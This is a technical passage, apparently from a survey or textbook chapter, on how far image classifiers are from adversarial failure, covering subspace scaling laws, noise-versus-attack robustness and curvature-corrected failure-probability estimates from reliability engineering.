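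### Proving that a point is nearest

Ruling out a nearer failure requires a lower bound on the distance that matches the attack's upper bound. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) explain how to compute the exact distance, in principle, for networks of ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into regions, and its scores are linear inside each region. Finding the nearest failure within one region is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Solving this problem in every region would give the exact distance, but there are far too many regions. Their own attack samples a few hundred regions near the best point found so far, so it too gives only an upper bound.

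Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, get a proof from a limit on how fast the gradient can change. They consider the function

½‖r‖² + η g(x + r)

for a fixed positive number η. At r* the margin is zero, so the function equals ½‖r*‖² there, and its minimum over all r can't exceed that value. Each η therefore gives a lower bound on the distance to failure, provided that one can find the function's true minimum.

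The Hessian is the matrix of the margin's second derivatives. If its eigenvalues are nowhere below some negative number m, the function is convex for every η up to 1/|m|, and ordinary gradient descent finds its minimum. Singla and Feizi choose the η that gives the highest lower bound and check whether the minimising point lies on the boundary. If it does, the lower bound equals that point's distance, so no nearer failure exists.

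The optimality conditions show when this can work. The required η is the Lagrange multiplier, ‖r*‖/‖∇g(x + r*)‖, so the proof goes through if

|m|·‖r*‖ ≤ ‖∇g(x + r*)‖.

The boundary's curvature is the tangential part of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so the inequality guarantees almost the same limit on curvature at the design point as Li and colleagues need for their small-noise formula. The proof requires a much stronger assumption than theirs, though, because m must bound the second derivative everywhere, not just at the design point.

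Singla and Feizi tried this on MNIST with fully connected networks of smooth sigmoid units. The proof rarely succeeded after ordinary training, so they also trained networks with a penalty on the curvature bound.

| Layers (1,024 units each) | Points proved nearest, ordinary training | Points proved nearest, curvature penalty | Accuracy, ordinary / penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24% | 44.17% | 98.77% / 98.30% |
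| 3 | 0.12% | 22.59% | 98.52% / 97.60% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 19.53% | 98.22% / 95.24% |

The bound on the second derivatives is looser for deeper networks because it multiplies the largest amplification each layer can produce, and the product quickly exceeds any second derivative the network really has. When the proof fails, the method still returns a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failure. For four-layer networks, this lower bound averaged only 0.0045 after ordinary training, compared with 1.05 after training with a light penalty. Bounding the second derivatives only near the input raised the average for ordinarily trained two-layer networks from 0.50 to 0.58, but did not significantly raise it for deeper ones.

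Each of these proofs also covers only one rival label, normally the one with the second-highest score. Proving that a point is the nearest failure of any kind requires a lower bound for every other label too. The method also needs second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack where their linear regions meet. Singla and Feizi worked around this only for two-layer networks, using a smooth function that stays below the margin.

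Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a later, weaker guarantee by Brau and colleagues (2022). For images close enough to the boundary, the gradient at the image is within a chosen angle of the normal at the nearest boundary point. This supports starting a search along the gradient, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will end at the nearest boundary point.

The proofs in the table cover networks of up to four fully connected layers, about a thousand units wide, on small greyscale digits, and most of them depend on training that keeps the curvature low. For the far larger CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in their 2026 study, Scionis and colleagues had only upper bounds on the distance to failure. Certificates based on Gaussian noise scale to ImageNet, but they bound this distance for a smoothed version of the classifier, not for the classifier itself.

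## Distance to failure in random and worst-case directions

An attack searches all d dimensions of the input space for the nearest failure, whereas Gaussian noise pushes the input in a random direction. Fawzi and colleagues connected the two cases by studying semi-random noise, in which an adversary finds the shortest failing perturbation, r*_S, within a subspace S spanned by m independent random directions. If m = d, the adversary can search the whole space, so r*_S is the shortest failing perturbation overall, r*. If m = 1, the adversary can only choose how far to move along a random line, and which way. Their main result is that ‖r*_S‖ is about √(d/m) times ‖r*‖, as long as the decision boundary is flat enough.

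### The law for linear scores

Suppose the scores are linear and there is only one rival class. Let w be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and let G be the correct class's score minus the rival's at the input. The shortest perturbation that makes the two scores equal is parallel to w and has length G/‖w‖.

Inside S, the part of w perpendicular to S has no effect, because no allowed perturbation has a component along it. Only the projection of w onto S, written P_S w, matters. The shortest failing perturbation in S has length G/‖P_S w‖, and so

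‖r*_S‖ / ‖r*‖ = ‖w‖ / ‖P_S w‖.

The lead G has dropped out, leaving only the length of a fixed vector's projection onto a random subspace. This length has the same distribution if we fix the subspace and rotate the vector at random instead, so we can let S be the span of the first m coordinate axes and replace w/‖w‖ with a random unit vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the first m add up to m/d on average. The projection therefore has length about √(m/d), and the failing perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as r*.

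Fawzi and colleagues bound the error with a known inequality for random projections. For any small δ, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) ≤ ‖r*_S‖ / ‖r*‖ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m),

where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m),

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

Neither constant depends on d. The table shows their square roots at δ = 0.05, next to the actual range of the middle 90% of cases when the boundary is a plane and m is much smaller than d. Both columns are in units of √(d/m)·‖r*‖.

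| m | Guaranteed range | Actual 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 to 33 | 0.51 to 16 |
| 10 | 0.61 to 2.2 | 0.74 to 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.90 to 1.13 | 0.93 to 1.08 |

The law is precise for large m but only a rough guide for a single random line, mostly because the distance itself varies widely from line to line. Some lines run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it extremely far away, so the average distance along a random line is infinite. The median is about 1.5·√d·‖r*‖.

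With L classes the guaranteed probability drops to 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. For ten classes and δ = 0.05 this is negative, so a useful guarantee needs a smaller δ and wider constants.

### The theorem for curved boundaries

Fawzi and colleagues extend the law to nonlinear classifiers using the ball-based curvature κ described earlier, which they measure on the boundary between the correct class and one other class. A ball of radius 1/κ can touch any point of that boundary from either side without crossing it.

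This κ depends on how close parts of the boundary are to each other, as well as on local bending. If two parallel flat sheets of boundary are a distance D apart, a ball between them can have a radius of at most D/2, so κ is at least 2/D even though neither sheet bends. κ also reflects the thinness of the tube in the earlier example, because no ball inside the tube can have a radius above 5, so κ is at least 0.2.

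Let r be the shortest perturbation that reaches the chosen rival. The theorem requires

κ‖r‖ ≤ 0.2·m / (ζ₂d).

Under this condition, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the ratio ‖r_S‖/‖r‖ lies between

(1 − 0.625·κ‖r‖ζ₂d/m) · √ζ₁ · √(d/m)

and

(1 + 2.25·κ‖r‖ζ₂d/m) · √ζ₂ · √(d/m),

where r_S is the shortest perturbation in S that reaches the same rival. When κ is zero, this is the result for linear scores. When κ is as large as the condition allows, the two brackets equal 0.875 and 1.45, so within the permitted range curvature changes the law by less than half.

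The proof compares a circular arc with its tangent. A ball of radius 1/κ on the failure side touches the boundary at the design point. Every point in this ball fails, so a perturbation that reaches the ball is long enough to cause failure, which gives the upper bound. A second ball of the same radius touches the boundary there from the input's side. It contains no failures, so a perturbation must leave this ball to cause failure, which gives the lower bound. For either ball, the shortest perturbation within S points in the same direction as it would if the boundary were the tangent plane. The problem therefore reduces to the two-dimensional plane that contains this direction and r, where each ball's cross-section is a circle.

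In that plane, a path at angle θ to r reaches the tangent line after a distance ‖r‖/cos θ. If the circle is large, the path reaches it after a distance that differs from this by a fraction of about

½·κ‖r‖·tan²θ.

The constants 0.625 and 2.25 come from replacing this approximation with strict inequalities. The result for linear scores implies that 1/cos²θ is at most ζ₂d/m with high probability, and substituting this bound gives the theorem.

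Because κ covers one pair of classes at a time, the junctions where different rivals' boundaries meet don't violate the condition. The shortest failing perturbation in S is the shortest over all the rivals, so the argument can bound each rival separately and ignore the junctions. Rivals too far away to supply the shortest perturbation don't need to satisfy the condition.

### How demanding the condition is

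In the running example, d = 3,072 and the nearest failure is 0.23 away. For a single random direction (m = 1) and δ = 0.05, ζ₂ is about 1,087, so the balls on both sides of the boundary must have a radius of about 3.8 million to meet the condition. This is far more than 55, the diagonal of the cube that contains all CIFAR-10 images. For a subspace of 31 dimensions, about 1% of d, the required radius is about 280.

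Much of this severity comes from the proof, but some condition that scales with m/d is unavoidable. If the failure set is a ball of radius R, a typical m-dimensional subspace through the input misses it unless R is at least about 2‖r‖d/m. For a line in the example, this minimum radius is about 1,400. With R = 100, fewer than one random line in 5,000 reaches the failure set, so the √d law fails completely. If instead the input lies inside a ball of radius 100 and everything outside it fails, a line at a typical angle reaches failure at a distance of 5.2, compared with 12.7 for a flat boundary.

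To check whether trained networks satisfy the condition, Fawzi and colleagues plotted the boundaries of three classifiers in planes that contained r* and one random direction, because they considered κ too hard to estimate in high dimensions. The boundaries were nearly flat except at junctions. For one classifier, the curvature they read from these plots met the condition when m was around a thousandth of d. They acknowledged that this curvature was not the κ in their theorem.

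The gap between the two measures is large. The curvature in a random tangent direction is usually close to the average of all the principal curvatures, so a few sharply bent directions hardly show up in such a plot. But κ is at least as large as the sharpest of them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show sections of a network's boundary near a single image that range from flat to highly curved, depending on the directions that span the plane. The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary between each pair of classes, which networks of ReLU units don't have. At a crease, no ball fits on the sharper side, so κ is infinite. The theorem therefore explains why the law could hold for a gently curved classifier, but showing that it holds for real networks requires measuring the perturbations.

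### Measured perturbations in random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues measured ‖r*_S‖ and ‖r*‖ for 1,000 images per network, with a new random subspace for each image, and divided their ratio by √(d/m), which should give a value close to 1. They tested subspaces from a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimension. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for the smallest subspaces, alongside the values an exactly flat boundary would produce.

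| Network | Approximate m | Measured | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST | 8 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10 | 31 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F on ImageNet | 1,505 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19 on ImageNet | 1,505 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

The agreement is good for such a simple formula. Random projection alone would produce most of the spread for the small networks. The spread for the ImageNet networks is three to four times larger than random projection would produce, so it must come mainly from differences between images or from errors in the search. With 1,000 images, the excess of 4% to 8% for the last three networks is too large to be chance. It could mean that their boundaries bend slightly away from the input on average.

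Interpreting the measured ratios more precisely is risky because of the search method. Fawzi and colleagues found both lengths with a version of DeepFool, which work on later attacks has shown can greatly overstate ‖r*‖. Some of the error cancels in the ratio because both lengths came from the same kind of search. But if the search overstated ‖r*‖ by a larger factor than ‖r*_S‖, the true ratios are higher than the measured ones.

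The experiment also tests the boundary at shorter distances than noise reaches. At m = d/100, a failing perturbation is about ten times as long as r*. In the running example, the noise is 24 times as long as r*. For an ImageNet image with the same 1% failure rate and a flat boundary, the noise would be about 170 times as long. A boundary that stays close to its tangent plane at ten times the minimum distance may be far from it at these larger distances.

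Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the law differently, by fixing a limit on the perturbation's length and measuring how often a gradient attack confined to a random m-dimensional subspace succeeded. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When they plotted the success rate against the limit multiplied by √(m/d), the curves for different m nearly coincided. The trade-off between length and dimension therefore holds across a range of success rates, as well as for the average shortest perturbation.

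The exponent depends on how one measures the size of the change. If the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel, the success rate depends on the limit multiplied by m/d, without the square root. This difference follows if the classifier is linear. Changing m random pixels by the same amount, each in its harmful direction, then shifts the output in proportion to the sum of the sizes of their weights, which is about m/d of the total for all pixels. Under a Euclidean limit, the largest possible shift is proportional to the square root of the sum of their squared weights, which falls only by a factor of about √(m/d). Godfrey and colleagues take the close fit as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly near an image.

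### Mostly random noise with a little choice

Because of the square root, cutting an adversary's dimensions by a factor of 100 makes the required perturbation only ten times as long. In the running example, an adversary restricted to 31 of the 3,072 dimensions, chosen at random, needs a perturbation of length about 2.3, compared with r* for an adversary that can use all of them. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 is longer, at 5.5, but causes an error only 1% of the time.

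Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a cauliflower and three perturbations that each cause the VGG-F network to label it as an artichoke. The random perturbation is plainly visible, as expected when √d is around 400. The perturbation chosen from combinations of ten random directions is much fainter, and the law predicts that it is shorter than the random one by a factor of about √10.

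The subspace need not be strictly random. In another demonstration, they allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and rescaled within the image, with d/m equal to about 228. The law gives a perturbation about 15 times as long as r*. The perturbation they found changed the network's label to "pineapple", and they could not tell the altered picture from the original by eye.

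*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) gives a lower bound on the fraction of inputs that an adversary can fool within a subspace. The bound depends on the classifier's margin and on how well the subspace aligns with the classifier's gradients. A random subspace of about √d dimensions is enough to fool some fraction of inputs with perturbations of length around d^(1/4), which matches √(d/m) for m = √d. In subspaces built from the most common gradient directions, perturbations whose length doesn't grow with d are enough. The √(d/m) law therefore describes an adversary whose directions are unrelated to the classifier, and an adversary who can choose the subspace may need much smaller perturbations.

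### From a random line to a failure rate

When the boundary is a plane, the failure rate under Gaussian noise follows from the distances to failure along random directions. A Gaussian noise vector is a random direction multiplied by a length, which is almost always close to σ√d. If everything beyond the boundary fails, noise in a given direction fails when the boundary is closer than σ√d along that direction. The failure rate is therefore the fraction of directions in which the boundary is closer than σ√d.

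If the boundary is a plane, its distance along a random unit direction v is ‖r*‖ divided by the component of v along r*. That component behaves like a standard normal variable divided by √d, so the boundary is closer than σ√d when the normal variable exceeds β = ‖r*‖/σ. The fraction of directions for which this happens is Φ(−β), the same as the flat estimate.

In the running example, the median distance to the boundary along a random line is about 19, but the noise has a length of only 5.5, so nearly all the failures come from the 1% of directions in which the boundary is unusually close. The typical distance, of order √d·‖r*‖, matters only when σ is about as large as ‖r*‖, and a flat boundary then gives a failure rate of 16%.

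Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, work with failure rates directly. They fix a rate P_f and ask how strong the noise has to be to reach it. For a linear classifier in isotropic Gaussian noise, and P_f below one third, their theorem becomes

1/√(2 ln(1/P_f)) ≤ σ/‖r*‖ ≤ 1/√(1 − √(3P_f)).

At a failure rate of 1%, σ must be between 0.33 and 1.10 times ‖r*‖. If the decision boundary is a plane, σ is exactly 0.43 times ‖r*‖. As failures become rarer, the upper limit approaches 1 while the exact value for a plane tends to zero, so only the lower limit is informative for rare events.

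The theorem also covers correlated noise, whose effect depends on its spread along the normal to the boundary. If the total noise power stays fixed and the normal has no special relation to the noise's main directions, the factor between the two kinds of robustness is still about √d. For noise drawn uniformly from balls in other norms, the factor is also of order √d when the normal is random, except for the norm that sums absolute pixel changes, where it grows like √(2d ln d). The factor is smaller for a classifier that uses only one pixel when the noise is uniform and independent on every pixel, because the problem is then one-dimensional and the other pixels don't add to the classifier's robustness.

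For nonlinear classifiers, Franceschi and colleagues replace the curvature condition with one that is easier to interpret. They assume that, within some radius of the input, the boundary stays between two planes parallel to its tangent plane, at distances (1 − γ)‖r*‖ and (1 + γ)‖r*‖ from the input. The boundary may have creases between them. The radius must be large enough to include nearly all the noise. They note that the conditions only need to hold with high probability, which makes the assumption more realistic.

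If the boundary satisfies this condition with γ = 0.1, the failure rate in the running example is between about 0.5% and 1.8%, instead of exactly 1%. At β = 4.75, the same γ allows rates that differ by a factor of more than 100. Slight curvature can also require a large γ. In the earlier example with every principal curvature equal to 0.01, the boundary recedes by about 0.15, so γ must be at least 0.65.

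Their experiments support the scaling more than they support precise failure rates. On a linear MNIST classifier, they fitted one constant to the noise strength that gives a 1.5% failure rate, then used it unchanged for the VGG-19 network on 200 ImageNet images. The formula predicted this strength well for uniform noise in every norm they tried. In the Euclidean case, it gives a 1.5% failure rate at a noise length of 0.51·√d·‖r*‖, while the factor for a flat boundary is 0.46. They also treated the rounding of pixel values as uniform noise and predicted how many bits per pixel value each image would need. In a test on 8,000 images, most kept their label at about three bits per pixel value.

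The Gaussian test used 30,000 ImageNet images with noise only on nearly white pixels. For a failure rate of 15%, the theory predicts a noise length between ½√d·‖r*‖ and 2√d·‖r*‖. Most results fell in this range, but images with many white pixels often needed more noise. Franceschi and colleagues suggest this is because white pixels are often background, so the boundary's normal is not random relative to them. The test is loose, because a fourfold increase in σ can raise the failure rate from 2% to 31% for a plane at a fixed distance.

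### Stability in noise alongside fragility to attack

Later work asks when a classifier can look stable under random testing while almost every input has a failure nearby. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, start with a flat boundary and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ℓ around the input. The probability of failure is at most

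½(1 − ‖r*‖²/ℓ²)^(d/2).

For fixed ‖r*‖ and ℓ, this shrinks exponentially as d grows. Sutton and colleagues conclude that looking for adversarial weakness by random sampling requires exponentially many samples.

That conclusion depends on keeping the total length of the noise fixed as the number of pixels grows, which shrinks the noise per pixel. If the noise per pixel stays at σ, ℓ grows like σ√d and the bound approaches ½exp(−β²/2), which doesn't depend on the dimension. In the running example, this limit is 3.3% and the true failure rate is 1%, so a few hundred samples would almost certainly reveal some failures. Sutton and colleagues note that Gaussian noise behaves like noise from a ball whose radius grows with √d, but they don't treat this as an exception to their conclusion.

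The result extends to curved boundaries if the slope of the boundary relative to a plane is limited. The extended bound is informative only if this slope is smaller than the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the noise. In the running example, the slope would have to be below about 0.04, so this condition is also demanding when the noise is much longer than r*.

Their most interesting result concerns the margin between two classes that fill the halves of a ball, with a flat boundary between them. If a fixed gap separates the halves, noise of fixed length almost never causes failure in high dimensions, although an attack can still cross the gap. Without a gap, the failure rate stays above zero however large d becomes. The reliability index β explains both cases. The standard deviation per coordinate of fixed-length noise falls like 1/√d. Without a gap, the typical distance to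 the boundary falls at the same rate, so β stays about the same, but with a gap the distance can't fall below a fixed value, so β grows like √d. A classifier therefore looks safe in noise but remains open to attack when its margin is large compared with the noise per pixel and small compared with the whole image.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that a short distance to failure can be unavoidable. It assumes that a smooth function generates images from a vector of k independent standard normal variables and stretches distances by at most a factor Λ. If no class covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier at least 80% of images lie within 2Λ of one with a different label. If we scale the images to have the same average length as the normal vector, about √k, that length is far greater than 2Λ when k is large and the function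 is smooth. The proof uses the fact that, among sets of a given Gaussian probability, half-spaces have the least probability close to their boundary. It is uncertain whether natural images fit this model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as an open question whether real data have enough structure that such arguments don't apply.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same contrast in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. As the dimension grows, the increase in error from requiring robustness vanishes if the model may fail on a fixed small fraction of random perturbations, but not if it must tolerate every perturbation.

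Sutton and colleagues also tested trained networks, and a flat boundary fits only part of their results. For each test image on which a gradient-based attack could fool the network, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, with lengths up to a fixed multiple of the attack's length. The table gives the percentage of these images that the network misclassified under at least one random perturbation. The first two rows give medians over pairs of classes.

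| Network | Up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs of classes | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

Random perturbations five times as long as the attack usually caused no failure, as the theory predicts. But at ten times the length, failures are far more common than a flat decision boundary would produce. On CIFAR-10, the bound of Sutton and colleagues allows at most about 0.02% of images to fail in 2,000 draws, and the observed figure is two thousand times higher. On ImageNet, a flat boundary would almost never produce a failure.

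Weak attacks could explain much of the CIFAR-10 result. If the nearest failures were actually at about 60% of the reported distance, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed failure rate for noise ten times as long as the reported distance. It would still give too few failures for noise five times as long, unless the attack's error varied between images. On ImageNet, the reported distance would have to be about nine times too large for the images that failed. Alternatively, the boundary may bend toward some images, so that noise reaches it more often than the distance to the nearest failure alone would suggest.

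## How boundary curvature changes the failure probability

The flat estimate Φ(−β) replaces the decision boundary with its tangent plane at the design point. Including the boundary's principal curvatures κ_i gives a paraboloid instead, whose height above the plane is ½Σκ_i t_i² at sideways distances t_i. Breitung calculated the failure probability for this shape in *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals* (1984) and found that the quadratic approximation's relative error approaches zero as the failure region moves farther away, whereas the linear approximation can leave large relative errors.

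### Breitung's correction

Split the noise σZ into its component along r*, which is σ times a standard normal variable Y, and its d − 1 sideways components σT_i along the principal directions. A draw fails when its component along r* exceeds the distance to the boundary at that sideways position:

σY ≥ ‖r*‖ + ½σ²Σκ_i T_i².

Dividing by σ gives Y ≥ β + S, where

S = ½σ Σκ_i T_i².

S is the extra distance to the boundary beyond β, in noise units, at the sideways position where the noise lands. It is negative where the boundary is closer than β. Because Y is independent of the T_i, the failure probability is the average of Φ(−β − S) over the sideways noise.

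The paraboloid leaves out how the boundary function bends along r*. *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* explains that this bending hardly matters when β is large, because the probability then falls off much faster along the normal than parallel to the boundary, so failures concentrate just past the boundary.

Breitung's formula follows from one more approximation. For large β and small S, Φ(−β − S) is close to Φ(−β)exp(−βS). Since βσ = ‖r*‖, the exponent is −½‖r*‖Σκ_i T_i², which splits into a separate term for each direction. The average of exp(−½aT²) over a standard normal T is (1 + a)^(−1/2) whenever a is above −1. Multiplying the averages gives

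P_f ≈ Φ(−β) · ∏(1 + ‖r*‖κ_i)^(−1/2).

Engineers call this curvature-corrected estimate the second-order reliability method (SORM). They write the product ‖r*‖κ_i in noise units, as β·σκ_i.

The correction factor does not depend on the noise level σ. Halving σ halves the setback S but doubles β, so the density falls twice as steeply with each unit of setback, and the two effects cancel as long as the approximation holds. If the noise is correlated, the curvatures must first be converted to coordinates in which the noise is isotropic, as *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* does for electricity grids. A bend then has a larger effect in a direction where the noise spreads widely.

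### Why the product ‖r*‖κ matters

The quantity 1 + ‖r*‖κ_i also determines whether the design point really is the nearest failure. A boundary point at a small sideways distance t in direction i has a squared distance from the input of

(‖r*‖ + ½κ_i t²)² + t² ≈ ‖r*‖² + (1 + ‖r*‖κ_i)t².

If 1 + ‖r*‖κ_i were negative, this neighbouring point would be closer than the supposed nearest one. Every principal curvature at a nearest point must therefore be at least −1/‖r*‖, the curvature of a sphere centred on the input. If a curvature equals that value, neighbouring points are as close to the input as the nearest one, to this order of approximation, and Breitung's factor becomes infinite.

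The factor follows from the same expression. Sideways along the boundary, the noise density falls like a bell curve of width σ/√(1 + ‖r*‖κ_i), compared with σ along a plane. Each term in the product is the ratio of these two widths. When ‖r*‖κ_i is 3, the boundary bends away fast enough to halve the width, and therefore the failure rate. When it is −0.75, the width doubles.

### Many tiny curvatures

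If all the products ‖r*‖κ_i are small, the logarithm of the factor is approximately

−½‖r*‖ Σκ_i.

The sum runs over d − 1 directions, so the factor differs noticeably from 1 once the average product is around 1/d. At exactly 1/d, the failure rate is about 39% below the flat estimate. In the running example, where d = 3,072 and ‖r*‖ = 0.233, an average product of 1/d corresponds to a radius of curvature of about 715, about thirteen times the diagonal of the cube that contains all CIFAR-10 images.

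The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues on random directions requires a bound of the same scale on κ‖r‖, which for a single random direction must be at most a small constant divided by d. Their κ is a worst-case value, whereas Breitung's factor depends mainly on the sum, in which curvatures of opposite sign cancel. In the example, the failure rate rises by only about 8% if half the products are +0.01 and half are −0.01, because the sum is close to zero, but it falls by a factor of more than a million if all of them are +0.01.

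Now suppose that ‖r*‖κ_i = +0.001 in every one of the 3,071 tangent directions. This is the curvature of a ball-shaped failure set with a radius of about 233. Breitung's factor is

1.001^(−3071/2) = 0.2155,

which lowers the flat estimate of 1% to about 0.22%. If the product is −0.001 everywhere, so that the input lies inside such a ball and everything outside it fails, the factor is 4.65 and the estimate is about 4.6%. For two boundaries with the same nearest adversarial example, and with curvatures too slight to notice in a plot, Breitung's formula thus gives failure rates that differ by a factor of about twenty.

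### A shifted plane

The exact failure rate is about 0.14% for the boundary that bends away from the input and about 4.8% for the one that bends toward it. Breitung's formula overestimates the first rate by about 50% and slightly underestimates the second.

The exact values are easy to find because the setback hardly varies. It is proportional to ΣT_i², which has mean 3,071 and a standard deviation of only 78. With a product of +0.001, the setback S is 0.66 noise units on average and varies by about 0.017 from draw to draw. The noise almost always lands where the boundary is 0.66 units farther away than at the design point, so the failure rate is that of a plane moved back by this amount:

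P_f ≈ Φ(−(β + ½σΣκ_i)).

Here β + 0.66 is 2.99, which gives a failure probability of Φ(−2.99), or 0.14%. With a product of −0.001, the plane moves closer by 0.66 instead, and the failure probability is Φ(−1.67), or 4.8%.

Breitung's formula assumes that a setback of S multiplies the failure probability by exp(−βS), but the density on the moved plane changes by a factor of exp(−βS − S²/2). When S is 0.66 in either direction, the extra term lowers the density by 20%. The ratio of the probability beyond the plane to the density on it also changes, falling by 18% when the plane moves back and rising by 28% when it moves forward. For the boundary that bends away from the input, both corrections lower the failure rate. For the boundary that bends toward the input, they nearly cancel, so the good agreement there (4.6% against 4.8%) is mostly luck.

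The size of the error depends on σ, even though Breitung's factor does not. For a product of +0.001 in every direction:

| Noise σ | β | Flat estimate | Breitung | Shifted plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.65 | 1.6 in a million | 0.35 in a million | 0.31 in a million |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 1.0% | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 12% | 2.6% | 0.65% |

As the noise weakens, the setback shrinks and the two formulas converge, as expected from the asymptotic theory. With stronger noise, Breitung's formula can give impossible probabilities. At σ = 0.3 and a product of −0.001, it gives 102%, while the shifted plane gives 89%.

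The shifted plane comes from Adhikari, in *Asymptotic distribution method for structural reliability analysis in high dimensions*, who let the number of variables grow instead of β. His formula also allows for the variation in S:

P_f ≈ Φ(−(β + ½σΣκ_i) / √(1 + ½σ²Σκ_i²)).

In the running example the square root is 1.0001, so the simpler version is enough. He tested the formula by simulation on exact paraboloids with 35, 200 and 500 randomly chosen positive curvatures. It matched the simulations with 200 and 500 curvatures but was inaccurate with 35, especially at high β. A second version, which moves the plane and then applies a curvature factor there, was accurate in all three tests.

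In the test with 500 curvatures, none exceeded 0.016 in noise units, and the average setback was 2. If the curvatures are spread evenly up to that maximum and β is 3, the estimated failure probability is 1,350 per million with a flat boundary, 3.7 per million with Breitung's formula, and 0.38 per million with the shifted plane. Although the boundary is nearly straight in every direction, the flat estimate is too high by a factor of more than 3,000, and Breitung's by a factor of about ten.

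Hohenbichler and Rackwitz proposed another refinement in 1988, replacing β in Breitung's factor with φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density. *Reliability Analysis Using Parabolic Failure Surface Approximation* (Adhikari, 2004) derives their formula from a better approximation to Φ(−β − S) and shows that Breitung's formula is its leading term for large β. In the running example, the refinement replaces 2.33 with 2.67, which gives 0.17% for the boundary that bends away from the input and 5.8% for the one that bends toward it. The first estimate is closer to the exact value than Breitung's, but the second is farther from it. For a paraboloid, the refined formula is never below the exact value, because the logarithm of Φ(−β − S) curves downward as S changes and so lies below the straight line that the formula uses.

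### When each formula holds

Breitung's formula is accurate only when β is large and the typical setback is well below one noise unit. When many curvatures share a sign, the second condition means that ½‖r*‖Σκ_i must be small compared with β. In the running example this quantity is 1.54, which is too large compared with a β of 2.33.

The shifted plane can handle a large setback, provided that it is nearly the same in every draw. Even modest variation matters if β is large, because failures come disproportionately from the draws with the smallest setback. For the simple version, the spread of S multiplied by β should be well below 1. This product equals

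‖r*‖ √(½Σκ_i²),

which is 0.04 in the running example. The condition fails if a few directions contribute most of the curvature, because the setback then depends on how far a particular draw happens to move in those few directions.

The table compares the formulas for four exact paraboloids, all with β = 2.33 and a flat estimate of 1%.

| Product ‖r*‖κ | Exact | Breitung | Shifted plane |
|---|---|---|---|
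| +0.001 in all 3,071 directions | 0.14% | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| −0.001 in all 3,071 directions | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| +3 in two directions, 0 elsewhere | 0.21% | 0.25% | 0.015% |
| −0.9 in two directions, 0 elsewhere | 3.7% | 10% | 2.6% |

Breitung's formula works when the boundary bends sharply away from the input in two directions, but the shifted-plane estimate is too low by a factor of 14. Neither formula is reliable when the boundary bends sharply toward the input in two directions. In that case the boundary almost follows a sphere around the input, and Breitung's factor is close to becoming infinite.

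These errors can be avoided once the curvatures are known, because a computer can then draw the sideways components T_i at random and average Φ(−β − S) without running the classifier again. Adhikari notes that numerical integration also gives the exact answer for a paraboloid quite efficiently. He separates these errors from the error of treating the real boundary as quadratic, which remains however accurately the integral is computed.

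The quadratic approximation uses curvatures measured at a single point, but the noise lands about σ√d to the side, which is 5.5 in the running example. Suppose the boundary has a product of +0.001 in every direction at the design point, recedes as a paraboloid out to a sideways distance of 1, and stays level beyond that. Both formulas still give 0.22% and 0.14%, because the curvatures at the design point are the same as before. But the boundary has receded by only 0.002 where the noise lands, and the true failure rate is 0.94%. Both formulas give estimates that are far too high for the flat-ended tube described earlier, which has no curvature at its design point.

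Chiron considers the lack of an error measure the major weakness of both the flat and the curvature-corrected estimates. The boundary's behavior is hard to check when the function that defines it is a black box.

### The dispute over design points in high dimensions

Adhikari credits Fiessler, Neumann and Rackwitz with finding in 1979 that the failure probability for a fixed β can change a great deal as variables are added. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) concluded that procedures that perform well with few variables may become impractical with many variables, but that some simulation methods can handle them.

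Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, questioned whether the design point is significant for strongly nonlinear problems. Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010), in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, compared several methods and found that approximations based on the design point may not suit nonlinear problems with many variables. They thought advanced simulation was more appropriate, though even simulation may not be applicable in some extreme cases.

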